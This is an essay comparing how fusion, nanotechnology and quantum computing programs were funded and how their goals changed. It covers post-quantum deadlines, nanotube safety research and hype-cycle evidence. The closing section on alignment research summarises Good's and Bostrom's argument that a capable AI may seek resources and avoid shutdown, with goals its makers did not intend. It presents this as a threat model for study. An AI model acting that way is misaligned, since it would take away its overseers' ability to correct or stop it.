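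On December 2 the US government disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography now in use, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

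If that is right, preparing for quantum computers has already helped against a different threat. Organizations that need to abandon a weak method have a tested replacement, which they would lack if NIST had waited for a quantum computer. The size of this benefit is hard to judge because neither the companies nor the government had named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticized the government for this and noted that experts who could explain the problem were keeping quiet. Secrecy may be justified while people are still vulnerable, but it suspends the open checking that revealed weaknesses in SIKE and HAWK.

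### From a standard to a deadline

Otto describes the June 2026 order as moving the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. The order itself is narrower. Agencies must protect their most valuable and sensitive systems, not all of them, and the order sets separate dates for the two jobs that public-key cryptography does:

- by December 31, 2030, for agreeing on keys;
- by December 31, 2031, for digital signatures.

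Key agreement comes first because an attacker can record today's traffic and decrypt it later, whereas forging a signature requires a working quantum computer at the time. The order also calls for a rule that would require many federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

National security systems follow separate rules. New purchases for them must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027. The defense department requires its systems to support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 and to use it by the end of 2031, according to Skadden (2026), a law firm.

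The order did not fund the transition. In 2024, the White House had estimated that the transition would cost civilian agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Much of that would go toward finding where old encryption is embedded and replacing equipment that its makers cannot update.

Post-quantum cryptography has spread fastest where a few companies could make the change for everyone. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, which handles connections for a large share of websites, used post-quantum key agreement, usually combined with an older method. Anyone who recorded that traffic probably won't be able to decrypt it with a quantum computer. The move to post-quantum digital signatures has hardly begun. Whether the effort was in time depends on when a capable quantum computer arrives. Traffic recorded before the change remains exposed whatever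 agencies do now.

### The danger that lost its research program

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler calculated how fast self-copying machines could multiply. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy and the material did not run out, a single machine would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours, and they would outweigh the earth in less than two days.

A few people worked on this danger in advance. The Foresight Institute drafted safety guidelines in 1999 under which designers would ensure that no machine could copy itself in a natural environment, for example by making it depend on a fuel that does not exist in nature. In 2000 the researcher Robert Freitas calculated the physical limits on such machines. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it releases heat, so fast copying would be detectable. Machines that copied slowly enough to warm the planet by only about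 4 degrees Celsius would need around 20 months to consume the living world, which might leave time to respond.

Freitas's result was useful because it did not depend on a particular design. The guidelines were much harder to assess because no one had designed a fuel-dependent machine in enough detail to know how it might fail. Researchers therefore had no way to test the guidelines by trying to make such a machine escape, as cryptographers test a cipher by trying to break it.

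In its 2003 nanotechnology act, Congress ordered a study of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. The National Research Council reported in 2006, and its discussion of responsible development dealt mostly with the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines were possible, and recommended paying attention to loose nanoparticles instead.

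Spending money on nanoparticle hazards was reasonable, since workers were already breathing the particles. It also suited the program's leaders, who wanted to distance themselves from Drexler. But the hazard research now concerned existing materials, so we can learn little from it about preparing for a technology before it exists.

### What the safety money bought

In fiscal 2006, US agencies reported spending $37.7 million on research into the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology, about 3 percent of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's total. By the mid-2010s the share was roughly 7 percent. Education, together with research on social and ethical questions, received around 2 percent.

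The Government Accountability Office examined all 119 projects labeled as nanotechnology risk research in 2006 and found that 22 of them, with 18 percent of the money, were not mainly about risk. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, used a stricter test and counted only $13 million as highly relevant to risk, about 1 percent of the nanotechnology budget.

Reviewers also criticized the plan behind the spending. In 2008 the National Research Council concluded that the government's safety strategy lacked the basic elements of a strategy, including clear goals and a way to measure progress, and mainly listed work that agencies were already doing. A later review pointed to a conflict of interest because the same initiative both promoted nanotechnology and looked for its risks. The Congressional Research Service noted that at least one advocacy group wanted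 a moratorium on research and on new products with synthetic nanoparticles, arguing that regulators should act before science had established harm.

The most useful findings came from a specific worry about carbon nanotubes. Some are long, thin and durable, like the asbestos fibers that cause cancer in the lining of the lungs. Immune cells can engulf short fibers and carry them away, but they can't fully engulf long ones. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh injected several kinds of nanotube into the abdomens of mice. The long, straight tubes caused the same early inflammation and scarring as long asbestos fibers, while short or tangled tubes did not. The study showed which tubes to worry about, but people don't encounter nanotubes by injection, and the mice weren't followed long enough to see whether they developed cancer.

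Regulators and safety agencies used this kind of evidence. In 2013 the US workplace safety institute, NIOSH, recommended that workers breathe no more than 1 microgram of nanotubes per cubic meter of air, averaged over a working day. The legal limit for graphite, which some manufacturers had been citing for nanotubes, was 5,000 times as high. NIOSH chose 1 microgram partly because its instruments could not reliably measure less. Employers have no legal duty to follow the recommendation. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed nanotubes case by case as new chemicals and could require protective equipment or further tests.

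The agency often lacked basic information. In 2008 it asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made. About 30 did so in the first year, and the agency estimated that their reports left out roughly 90 percent of the materials likely to be on sale. It did not require such reports until 2017.

The social research is harder to evaluate. In 2005 the National Science Foundation gave about $11 million for two university centers, at Arizona State and Santa Barbara. The centers surveyed the public, organized citizens' panels and placed social scientists in laboratories to discuss the work with the researchers there. Some of those researchers changed small decisions as a result. There is little sign that the centers altered what agencies funded or what companies sold. But their leaders had mainly hoped to make institutions better at noticing problems early, and it is not obvious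 how to measure that.

### A danger precise enough to attack

| | Quantum code-breaking | Toxic nanomaterials | Self-copying machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | An attacker recovers a key or forges a signature | Illness that depends on material, shape, dose and exposure | Uncontrolled copying by a machine without a detailed design |
| Who could test a defense | Anyone with a computer and the published design | Laboratories with samples, animals and months to spare | Nobody, apart from calculating physical limits |
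| What people adopted | Common standards, with federal deadlines | Advisory limits and case-by-case rules | Voluntary guidelines |

Chemistry, like mathematics, sometimes allowed researchers to prepare for a danger in advance. The comparison with asbestos gave toxicologists a definite prediction about long fibers, which they tested in mice within a few years of starting to look. They had no similar prediction to test for "nanomaterials" as a class, because the term covers thousands of substances with little in common except size. A result for one kind of nanotube is almost no help in predicting the effects of silver particles in a bandage.

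Besides a precisely defined danger, cryptographers had a committed customer. The NSA needed the result for its own systems, and the government could require its suppliers to adopt it. Academics could build a reputation by breaking someone else's design, so much of the testing cost NIST nothing. Nanotoxicologists had no comparable customer, and the companies whose products they studied had little reason to help. With only these cases to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the precise definition and how much from the government's backing. SIKE and HAWK would probably have failed under scrutiny whoever was paying, but far fewer people might have had a reason to test them without the NSA and NIST.

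## Do publicly funded technologies follow a hype cycle?

Fusion budgets rose sharply in the 1970s and shrank in the 1980s, and nanotechnology spending peaked in 2010 and then fell for several years. People often explain such rises and falls with the hype cycle, the claim that expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse, and recover to a realistic level. If public research followed this pattern, a funder could wait out the disappointment and expect the technology to recover.

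### Gartner's curve

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew the first hype cycle in 1995 for companies deciding when to buy new technology. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five stages:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough or demonstration attracts attention, though there is usually nothing to buy yet.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: the press speculates, start-ups multiply and the first products show their faults.
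3. Trough of disillusionment: early trials fail in public, reporters lose interest and companies merge or close.
4. Slope of enlightenment: users learn what the technology is good for. At the start of this stage, often far fewer than 5 percent of potential users have adopted it.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off, at about 30 percent of potential users.

The curve plots visibility against maturity. Talk drives the first rise, and better performance and growing sales drive the second. Linden and Fenn expected most technologies to follow the curve "because the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". A typical technology would take five to eight years to move through it, and a "long-fuse" technology one or two decades. They classed nanotechnology as long-fuse and gave quantum computing as an example of a technology delayed by its need for advances in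 basic science.

They also allowed many exceptions. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies rise and fall repeatedly, and others stall, are absorbed into other products or die out. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* acknowledges that some never leave the trough. With this many exceptions, almost any history fits the model, so it is informative only if most technologies follow the main path.

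### How many technologies complete the cycle?

Using decades of Gartner's charts, The Economist estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of the technologies that sink into despondency, six in ten do not recover.

If the four in ten technologies that recover from the trough are the same ones as the fifth of all technologies that complete the cycle, then about half of all technologies enter the trough. Out of 100, roughly 20 would enter the trough and recover, 30 would enter it and not recover, and 50 would never enter it. Some of those 50 succeed without a crash, as cloud computing did, and others fade. Someone who backed every technology in the trough, expecting the recovery that the model predicts, would be wrong more often than right. The Economist listed carbon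 nanotubes, a prominent early nanotechnology, among those that had not come back in any meaningful sense.

The count extended a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany, who found that more than 50 of about 200 technologies had appeared on Gartner's main chart for only one year. Both counts depend on where Gartner placed each technology. According to Linden and Fenn, analysts decide placements by consensus, and in the early stages they rely mainly on how much hype they see. A technology can therefore reach the "peak" because analysts think people are excited about it, which makes the charts weak evidence that excitement follows the curve.

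In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) looked for independent evidence of the hype cycle. They followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal, they also counted news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and recommended defining the curve mathematically, so that analysts could calculate a technology's position from data. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They suggested looking for episodes of hype within ordinary models of how technologies spread, without assuming that every technology goes through the whole cycle.

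Some studies find a hype cycle. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes an analysis of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of the cycle for all three fuels it covered. But *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compares internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concludes that the patterns varied a lot. The superconductors caused a sensation after their discovery in 1986, then disappointed people because they were brittle and hard to make into wire. More than 30 years later, they are used in the magnets of SPARC, the fusion machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. This resembles the recovery in a hype cycle, but nobody could have planned for it using Gartner's timescales.

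Publicly funded technologies do get hyped, and disappointment often follows. But the evidence does not support the idea that recovery comes next, which is the stage a funder would most like to predict.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists have instead asked how expectations affect the people who hold them. Borup, Brown and colleagues, whose 2006 article *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* gave the field its name, called expectations "wishful enactments of a desired future", as quoted by Shi and Herniman. In other words, people act as if the future they hope for were on its way, which can help bring it about.

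Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, described a cycle that starts with a vague promise and leads to specific demands, money and a protected space for researchers. Fusion in the 1970s followed these steps.

1. Someone offers a technology as the solution to a problem that others already want solved. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that, with enough money, it might show fusion to be feasible by 1980.
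2. The claim attracts allies, who begin to plan around it. After the oil embargo, members of Congress wanted a source of energy that no foreign government could cut off.
3. The promise enters a plan with dates. The 1976 plan scheduled a demonstration plant for 1998, provided that each earlier machine worked well.
4. The dates become obligations. Congress rejected a later date as "unacceptable" and in 1980 put a plant by about 2000 into law, leaving out most of the planners' conditions.

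The date had begun as one of five options, but by the last step researchers had to explain themselves if they missed it. Nothing in the 1980 act, however, required Congress to pay for the plant.

Quantum computing went through the same steps with a better result. The Army held applicants to a roadmap written by scientists in the field, whose work it also funded. The last step hardly happened in nanotechnology, because Clinton's promises had no dates and no agency had to deliver on them.

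Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, adds that a promise can close off alternatives, because options without early support fall behind and then look like poor investments. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe how a promised technology comes to look necessary as more people organize their work around it. The 1996 fusion cuts fit this fairly well. To save the tokamak, researchers had dropped most of the alternatives, so they had few other options when Congress doubted the tokamak too.

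This theory explains how a promise becomes influential, but it does not predict which promises will do so or how long they will last. It is therefore even harder to refute than Gartner's model, which at least specifies an order of events.

### Why bold claims do well

A promise as broad as nanotechnology's is hard to check. Joly notes that for claims at this level "there are few ways to assess their validity". He quotes a US undersecretary of commerce who argued in December 2004 that halting progress in nanotechnology would be unethical because it might feed the hungry, clean up pollution and enable the blind to see, which nobody could test in time for a budget vote. A prominent failure can still damage such promises, as when the failure of gene therapy led critics to reassess the promise of biotechnology as a whole, according to Joly.

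Suppose two teams each want a grant to build a device that would be worth $1 billion, and each privately thinks it has a 10 percent chance of success. One team admits this, and the other claims 50 percent. A funder who believes both will value the projects at $100 million and $500 million and choose the second. A more cynical funder might divide every claim by five to allow for exaggeration, but would then value the projects at $20 million and $100 million and still choose the second. The honest team therefore has a good reason to claim 50 percent next time.

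Funders can weaken this incentive by paying for work whose claims they can test within a few years, as the Army did. Concern for reputation also helps if the same applicants will seek funding again, although someone who makes a promise about the next 20 years may have retired by the time it can be checked.

Drexler made the boldest promise in nanotechnology but received almost no government funding. Joly argues that a promise needs the support of specialists in the field, which Drexler lacked. Selin (2006) describes nanotechnology as full of promises and threats from the start, and people associated Drexler with the most vivid threat, gray goo. The promises that won funding were broad enough to impress politicians and close enough to existing work for scientists to endorse.

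### The trillion-dollar market

The best-known figure in nanotechnology was a forecast that the world market would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. McCray points out that "sober-minded science managers" made this forecast, not the movement's visionaries. The managers also predicted two million new jobs.

The forecast came out of a workshop that the National Science Foundation held in September 2000. Roco, who co-edited the workshop's report, and his colleagues added up industry estimates for 10 to 15 years ahead. Clinton had announced the initiative eight months before the workshop, so the forecast can't explain why he proposed it, but advocates repeated the forecast for years while Congress was increasing the budget.

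| Sector | Expected yearly value ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Materials | 340 |
| Electronics | 300 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 180 |
| Chemical production | 100 |
| Aerospace | 70 |

These come to $990 billion, and smaller items such as health care and instruments took the total past $1 trillion. For pharmaceuticals, the forecasters assumed that about half of all production would depend on nanotechnology. For chemicals, they started with $30 billion of existing sales that relied on catalysts with nanoscale structure and assumed growth of 10 percent a year, which gives about $104 billion after 13 years. They calculated jobs by dividing the $1 trillion by $500,000 per worker, which gives two million workers.

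The total therefore included industries that already existed and would have grown anyway. Chipmakers were planning features smaller than 100 nanometers before the initiative began, so most of the $300 billion for electronics would have counted as nanotechnology even without new grants. Like Roco's later estimates, the forecast also counted the value of whole products. Under this method, a $20,000 car with a $100 coating containing nanoscale particles would add $20,000 to the total rather than $100.

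In 2005, McCray could name only stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics as major commercial products of nanoscale research. Yet by one measure the forecast came true early. The consultancy Lux Research estimated that products using nanotechnology brought in $339 billion worldwide in 2010 and $1.6 trillion in 2014. The National Science Foundation and the initiative's coordination office paid for that work. Another firm, BCC Research, counted more narrowly and estimated the 2014 market at about $26 billion, roughly a sixtieth of Lux's figure.

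Roco could fairly say that the forecast had succeeded as defined. But that definition made it a poor reason to fund the program, because it did not separate what the research would add from what industry was going to sell anyway. A much smaller forecast, covering the research's contribution alone, would have been more useful.

### Budgets, oil prices and elections

If public money followed a hype cycle, it would fall soon after expectations did. The table compares fusion appropriations with the world price of crude oil, both in 1977 dollars. The conversion uses consumer prices, so the figures are approximate.

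| Year | Fusion appropriation ($ million) | Oil price ($ per barrel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 46 | 3 |
| 1974 | 70 | 14 |
| 1977 | 312 | 14 |
| 1981 | 263 | 24 |
| 1984 | 275 | 17 |
| 1988 | 172 | 8 |
| 1996 | 94 | 8 |
| 2000 | 88 | 10 |

Oil explains the boom in fusion funding quite well. Congress had set the 1974 budget before the embargo, and over the next three years it more than quadrupled fusion funding. But the second oil shock, in 1979, had no such effect, and after inflation the fusion budget was smaller in 1981 than in 1977. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, after Congress had already started cutting fusion funding. Between 1988 and 1996 the oil price hardly changed, while fusion lost almost half of its remaining funding.

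Expectations for fusion do not fit the hype cycle much better. The government made its most ambitious promise, the 1980 act, three years after funding peaked in real terms. The cuts of the later 1980s look like disillusionment, since they came after officials admitted that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. The 1996 cut does not, since Princeton's tokamak had set a world record of 10.7 megawatts of fusion power in November 1994, the same month voters elected the Congress that cut the program by a third.

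Press attention alone did little to increase budgets. In March 1989, two chemists in Utah announced they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. Newspapers around the world covered it for weeks, and the University of Utah asked Congress for $25 million. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and Congress did not provide the money.

Reported federal spending on nanotechnology fell by 22 percent from 2010 to 2015, which seems to fit the curve better. But the Defense Department accounted for 70 percent of that fall, and its totals depended heavily on which projects it chose to label as nanotechnology. Excluding the department, spending fell by about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation, while Congress was capping spending across the government. Roco's publication counts grew strongly overall in the two decades to 2020, but they are an imperfect measure of expectations,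 since grants pay for many of the papers and scientists keep publishing after the public has lost interest.

Quantum computing is the clearest case of public funding continuing despite low expectations. Brandon Kirk Williams, a security researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recalls in *The U.S. Must Win the Quantum Computing Race* (2024) that many people joked that the machines would always be 10 to 20 years away, while the NSA and the Defense Department kept paying for the research. By 2024, international rivalry had become a main argument for more money. Williams cited more than $15 billion of Chinese investment and one projection that a quantum computer could break common encryption within six years. Arguments from rivalry can sustain a budget when results are slow, but they are hard to check. Nanotechnology's advocates had also warned, on thin evidence, that America was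 falling behind.

Private investment has swung more than public funding. Investment in quantum start-ups fell by about a quarter in 2023, while federal spending stayed near $1 billion. Fusion companies raised about $2.8 billion in the year to mid-2022, $1.4 billion the next year and $0.9 billion the year after that. Their funding later recovered, reaching $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026. The drop began as interest rates rose and investors were pulling back from start-ups of all kinds, so its resemblance to Gartner's curve may not be evidence of a hype cycle. It also continued despite the National Ignition Facility's success in December 2022, when a fusion reaction there released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target for the first time.

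## Why did the goals of these programs change?

Programs sometimes change their goals while their budgets are steady or growing, so funding cuts alone cannot explain these changes. The table starts from the 1980 fusion act, Drexler's 1986 book and the first public call for quantum computing proposals in 1996.

| | Original goal | About ten years later | About twenty years later | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
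| Fusion | 1980: a demonstration power plant around 2000 | 1990: commercial fusion power by 2025 | 2000: plasma and fusion science, with practical energy as the eventual aim and no date | Pilot plants and commercial power in the mid-2030s |
| Nanotechnology | 1986: machines that build products by positioning molecules | 1996: a larger federal program of nanoscale research, still at the planning stage | 2006: understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers | Nanoscale research for each agency's own purposes, and shared laboratories |
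| Quantum computing | 1996: finding out whether anyone can build a machine that breaks codes | 2004: a design for a logical qubit, with working parts | 2018: research, new centers and training, with no set machine or date | A quantum computer for scientific research by 2028 |

How much each program's goal seems to have changed depends on the starting date. From 1960 to 1972, according to Rowberg, the Atomic Energy Commission ran fusion in the same division as its basic research. In 1964, the congressional committee in charge cited new knowledge of plasma physics as one justification for funding fusion. So the program's turn toward science in fiscal 1996 was partly a return to an older arrangement.

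The National Nanotechnology Initiative has hardly changed its goal since it began, because molecular manufacturing was never part of it. The meaning of the word "nanotechnology" changed between 1986 and 2000, and with it the research that people could fund under that name. In quantum computing, researchers still want to build much the same machine, but the government now wants it for science as well as for breaking codes.

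### Exclusion by established scientists

Boundary work is scientists' effort to define who and what counts as legitimate science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, argued that scientists have no fixed definition of science. They can present it as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description best sets it apart from a rival. Those who win these disputes gain authority, jobs and research money, and can deny them to people they call pseudoscientists.

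Nanotechnology fits this explanation best. In November 2000, *Science* quoted Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, as saying that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) used interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and news stories from 1986 to 2005 to trace the dispute, and found that open hostility grew after the government had committed its money. Smalley had given keynote talks at the Foresight Institute's conferences in 1995 and 1997, but after Clinton announced the initiative and Bill Joy published his warning, scientists had a large program to protect.

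In April 2003 Christine Peterson, who had founded the institute with Drexler, testified to Congress about the risks of nanotechnology. That December, nobody from her side took part in the initiative's main workshop on the technology's effects on society. The institute then played down self-copying machines, and in 2005 it adopted the mission of ensuring the "beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", a goal that hardly anyone in the official program could have objected to.

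The exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley also came in December 2003. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue that staff at the magazine that published the letters helped stage the exchange, as part of an effort to simplify a complicated set of uncertainties.

These attacks came too late to explain the initiative's goal, which Roco's group had settled by 1999, but they may have helped keep molecular machines out afterwards. The boundary was also unclear, because scientists had used the same promises to win their funding. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers seeking the initiative's money had hyped nanotechnology "way beyond Drexler".

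Fusion does not fit this pattern well, because in 1995 Congress used the fiscal 1996 budget to change the program's goal against the wishes of established physicists, who were asking for bigger machines. Physicists rejected the Utah chemists' claim of room-temperature fusion in 1989, but the official program's goal stayed the same.

### Did Drexler's side provoke its critics?

Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) examines why molecular nanotechnology grew so slowly and compares it with cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. In both fields, advocates wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the scientists they most needed to recruit, those in neighboring fields. Those scientists resented seeing a poorly supported idea get more attention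 than their own work, and some wrongly assumed that it was also getting a lot of money.

Muehlhauser had strong doubts about this explanation. He thought both fields might have stayed small simply because their central claims were questionable, and he was "very uncertain" whether the advocates' behavior had made much difference. He had also studied these cases less thoroughly than his main one, bioethics.

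His account calls for caution for other reasons too. His detailed examples of exclusion, such as cryobiologists changing a society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out, come from cryonics, and his source for them was a cryonicist. He also dates the National Nanotechnology Initiative to President Bush in 2003, about three years too late. Drexler published a technical article five years before his popular book, although his detailed calculations came six years after the book.

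Popular outreach also had benefits. In 1990 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment began a study of miniaturization and invited Drexler to its workshop. Two years later he testified at Gore's hearing. Granqvist and Laurila argue that futurists' stories made officials and the public receptive to nanotechnology in general. If they are right, outreach helped the field grow while damaging the reputations of the people who did it.

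### Researchers who follow the money

In the late 1990s Congress was on course to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health in five years, while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that the nanotechnology initiative was one way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences. *The Ennobling Unity of Science and Technology* (2013) describes how scientists at the Department of Energy tried out several new descriptions of materials science, including "nanotechnology", that might suit the politics of the time.

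Peterson had noticed this by 1998, when she complained that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding". Drexler made a similar complaint, according to Salon (2003). He also believed that many scientists who saw promise in molecular manufacturing kept quiet for fear of looking like dreamers.

Scientists clearly relabeled existing work as nanotechnology, but that does not mean they stole the word from Drexler. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for machining surfaces to a precision finer than a nanometer. In October 1987, a year after *Engines of Creation* appeared, Britain's National Physical Laboratory was already offering money for nanotechnology, which it defined by size. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, agrees that the money gave existing fields a clear incentive to adopt the label. But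 he thinks the story of ordinary scientists robbing visionaries treats many separate fields as one. Sharing a name made the fields that had products more glamorous and gave credibility to those that had mostly promises.

A new label can also change the research. Rip and Voß point out in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (2013) that a broad term raises money for many fields but also puts pressure on them to be useful. A chemist who calls her catalyst work nanotechnology to get a grant may end up working on solar cells because the funder wants them. This pressure pulls research toward the funder's problems, which for nanotechnology did not include building an assembler.

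Relabeling explains much less about quantum computing. The physicists who built atomic clocks had good reason to describe their work as quantum computing, but they also built the first quantum logic gate. The Army also set milestones, so old work under a new name would not have lasted long.

### What the patron needs

The NSA needed to know when its codes would become unsafe, and that need lasted through several administrations. This makes quantum computing the best example of a funder keeping a program's goal stable. But a funder protects the goal it cares about, which may be narrower than the researchers' own. By 2010 the NSA and the Army were discouraging proposals for new quantum algorithms. In fusion, the weapons program kept paying for the National Ignition Facility but had no use for the more efficient lasers that a power plant would require.

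This explanation works badly for nanotechnology, which had plenty of patrons with needs of their own, including the Department of Defense, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. None of these agencies needed a molecular factory, so the money moved toward other work, which shows that a strong patron can cause drift as well as prevent it.

### The price of the next step

Cost best explains why the goals of fusion research changed. According to Rowberg, the magnetic fusion program started no major new facility between 1983 and the end of the century. In 1988, Congress refused to fund construction of an ignition experiment, citing the budget. In 1993, senators worried that money spent on the next American tokamak would be lost unless other countries committed to ITER.

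Rowberg thinks the cost of decades more research was also a major factor. At the fiscal 1988 level of $335 million a year, another 40 to 50 years would have cost roughly $13 billion to $17 billion. Plasma science was easier for Congress to support because it could produce results for years with modest-sized machines.

But the National Ignition Facility kept its goal even after going far over budget and missing its 2012 deadline. High costs seem to threaten a program's goal mainly when no funder urgently needs the result.

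### Measures that are easier to meet

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials can come to treat the rules they follow as more important than the purpose behind them. He called this the displacement of goals. It can happen in a research program if managers have to report progress every year toward a goal that is decades away.

Nanotechnology's managers reported papers, patents, revenue and spending, all of which can rise without progress toward any particular machine. Defining the field by size also made success almost certain. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have a subject "so broad that failure is not an option". But the organizers had chosen a broad goal before they began counting, so these measures probably did more to protect that goal than to create it.

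Quantum computing is an exception to this pattern. The intelligence agencies' roadmap set a target for 2012 that was specific enough for critics to see that researchers had missed it. Funders did not switch to counting papers, and the 2026 competition still requires working logical qubits.

### Was feasibility the real reason?

A simpler explanation is that quantum computing programs kept their goal because the goal was feasible, while nanotechnology programs dropped molecular manufacturing because it was not. This looks plausible in hindsight, because quantum error correction now works in experiments and nobody has built anything close to a molecular factory.

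Officials did not know this when they issued the first public call for quantum computing proposals in 1996. That year, Haroche and Raimond asked whether the technology was a dream or a nightmare. Theorists were still working on the threshold theorem, and no laboratory was close to meeting its conditions.

The evidence against molecular manufacturing was not decisive in 2003 either. Smalley had given no calculations for the reactions Drexler proposed, and Jones notes that the details of Drexler's technical work had gone largely unexamined. Congress had also dropped a proposed study of whether the technology was feasible. The New Atlantis argued for reinstating it, saying that critics who thought Drexler's ideas were fantasies should welcome a chance to disprove them.

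The decision to leave molecular manufacturing out therefore says little about whether it could work. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an idea is infeasible. Suppose also that agencies would leave out 95 percent of infeasible ideas, but also 80 percent of feasible ones that lack a patron and a laboratory base. Learning that the agencies left the idea out should raise her estimate only to

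(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54 percent.

These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever agencies reject most unfamiliar ideas, good or bad.

The feasibility explanation also fits fusion poorly. By the mid-1990s, Princeton's tokamak had set a world record for fusion power, while the largest quantum computers had a couple of qubits. If funders had judged the programs only by how feasible they looked, fusion would have had a stronger case than quantum computing for keeping its goal.

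A funder could reasonably have preferred quantum computing to Drexler's nanotechnology without deciding which was possible. A few people could do small quantum computing experiments right away, and a team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced its first quantum gate 16 months after the 1994 workshop. The threshold theorem then gave engineers an error rate to aim for. Drexler had calculations for finished machines, but there was no agreed way to start building them.

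Even this version of the explanation has two problems. The NSA became interested in quantum computing at almost the same time as the first experiments, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Molecular manufacturing also had few experiments partly because it had little funding. In 2003, the year Congress dropped the study, the team in Osaka moved single silicon atoms by mechanical force, so there was something to test.

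### Learning or drifting?

A program can be right to change its goal in response to evidence. Once physicists knew how poorly tokamaks held their heat, the Department of Energy had a good reason to abandon the dates in the 1980 act. Princeton also had a good reason to switch to the tokamak after the British team confirmed the Soviet results.

Any program that has drifted can claim to have learned, so it helps to have signs that an outsider can check:

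- New evidence about the old goal came before the change.
- The people who made the change announced it and gave their reasons.
- Someone kept paying to find out whether the old goal could be reached.
- Officials stopped using the old goal to win support.

None of these is conclusive, since a competent official can write down reasons for almost any decision. Together they are harder to fake.

| Sign | Fusion, fiscal 1996 | Nanotechnology, 2003 |
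|---|---|---|
| Evidence came first | Partly: physicists had known about the heat losses for over a decade | No: Smalley had raised objections, but nobody had tested the main proposal |
| Open decision with reasons | Yes: Congress ordered the change in writing and wanted to cut spending | No: Congress changed the subject of the study, and the act does not explain why |
| Old goal still under study | Yes: Congress asked for more work on alternatives to the tokamak | Barely: the National Research Council examined the question anyway, and a few small projects followed |
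| Old promise dropped | Partly: the program took a new name but kept practical energy as its ultimate aim | No: supporters still promised a revolution |

The fusion program's goals seem to have changed through slow learning, which a budget cut sped up. According to Rowberg, Congress had been pushing the program toward science since 1983, when the bad news about tokamaks was recent. But the size and timing of the cut had more to do with the deficit than with experimental results, since the latest result, Princeton's 1994 power record, was good.

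Nanotechnology in 2003 looks much more like drift, although the federal program had never adopted Drexler's goal. Leaving out molecular manufacturing would have been learning if Congress had kept the House's feasibility study and the study had found a fatal flaw in Drexler's chemistry.

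## How has alignment research been funded ahead of the systems it concerns?

Like molecular manufacturing, alignment research began with an argument about machines that nobody knew how to build. Private donors paid for most of the early work, and governments contributed little until companies were already selling capable AI systems. By 2026, AI agents were doing some of the research.

### An argument about goals

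In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so its successors could soon leave people far behind. It would be the last invention anyone needed to make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), developed that proviso into an argument with four steps:

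1. Human brains are physical objects, and no known law makes them the most capable thinkers possible.
2. A system can be good at reaching goals whatever those goals are, so greater capability does not guarantee better goals.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because it would usually achieve less otherwise.
4. People cannot easily specify everything they want, so a system may end up with a goal its makers did not intend.

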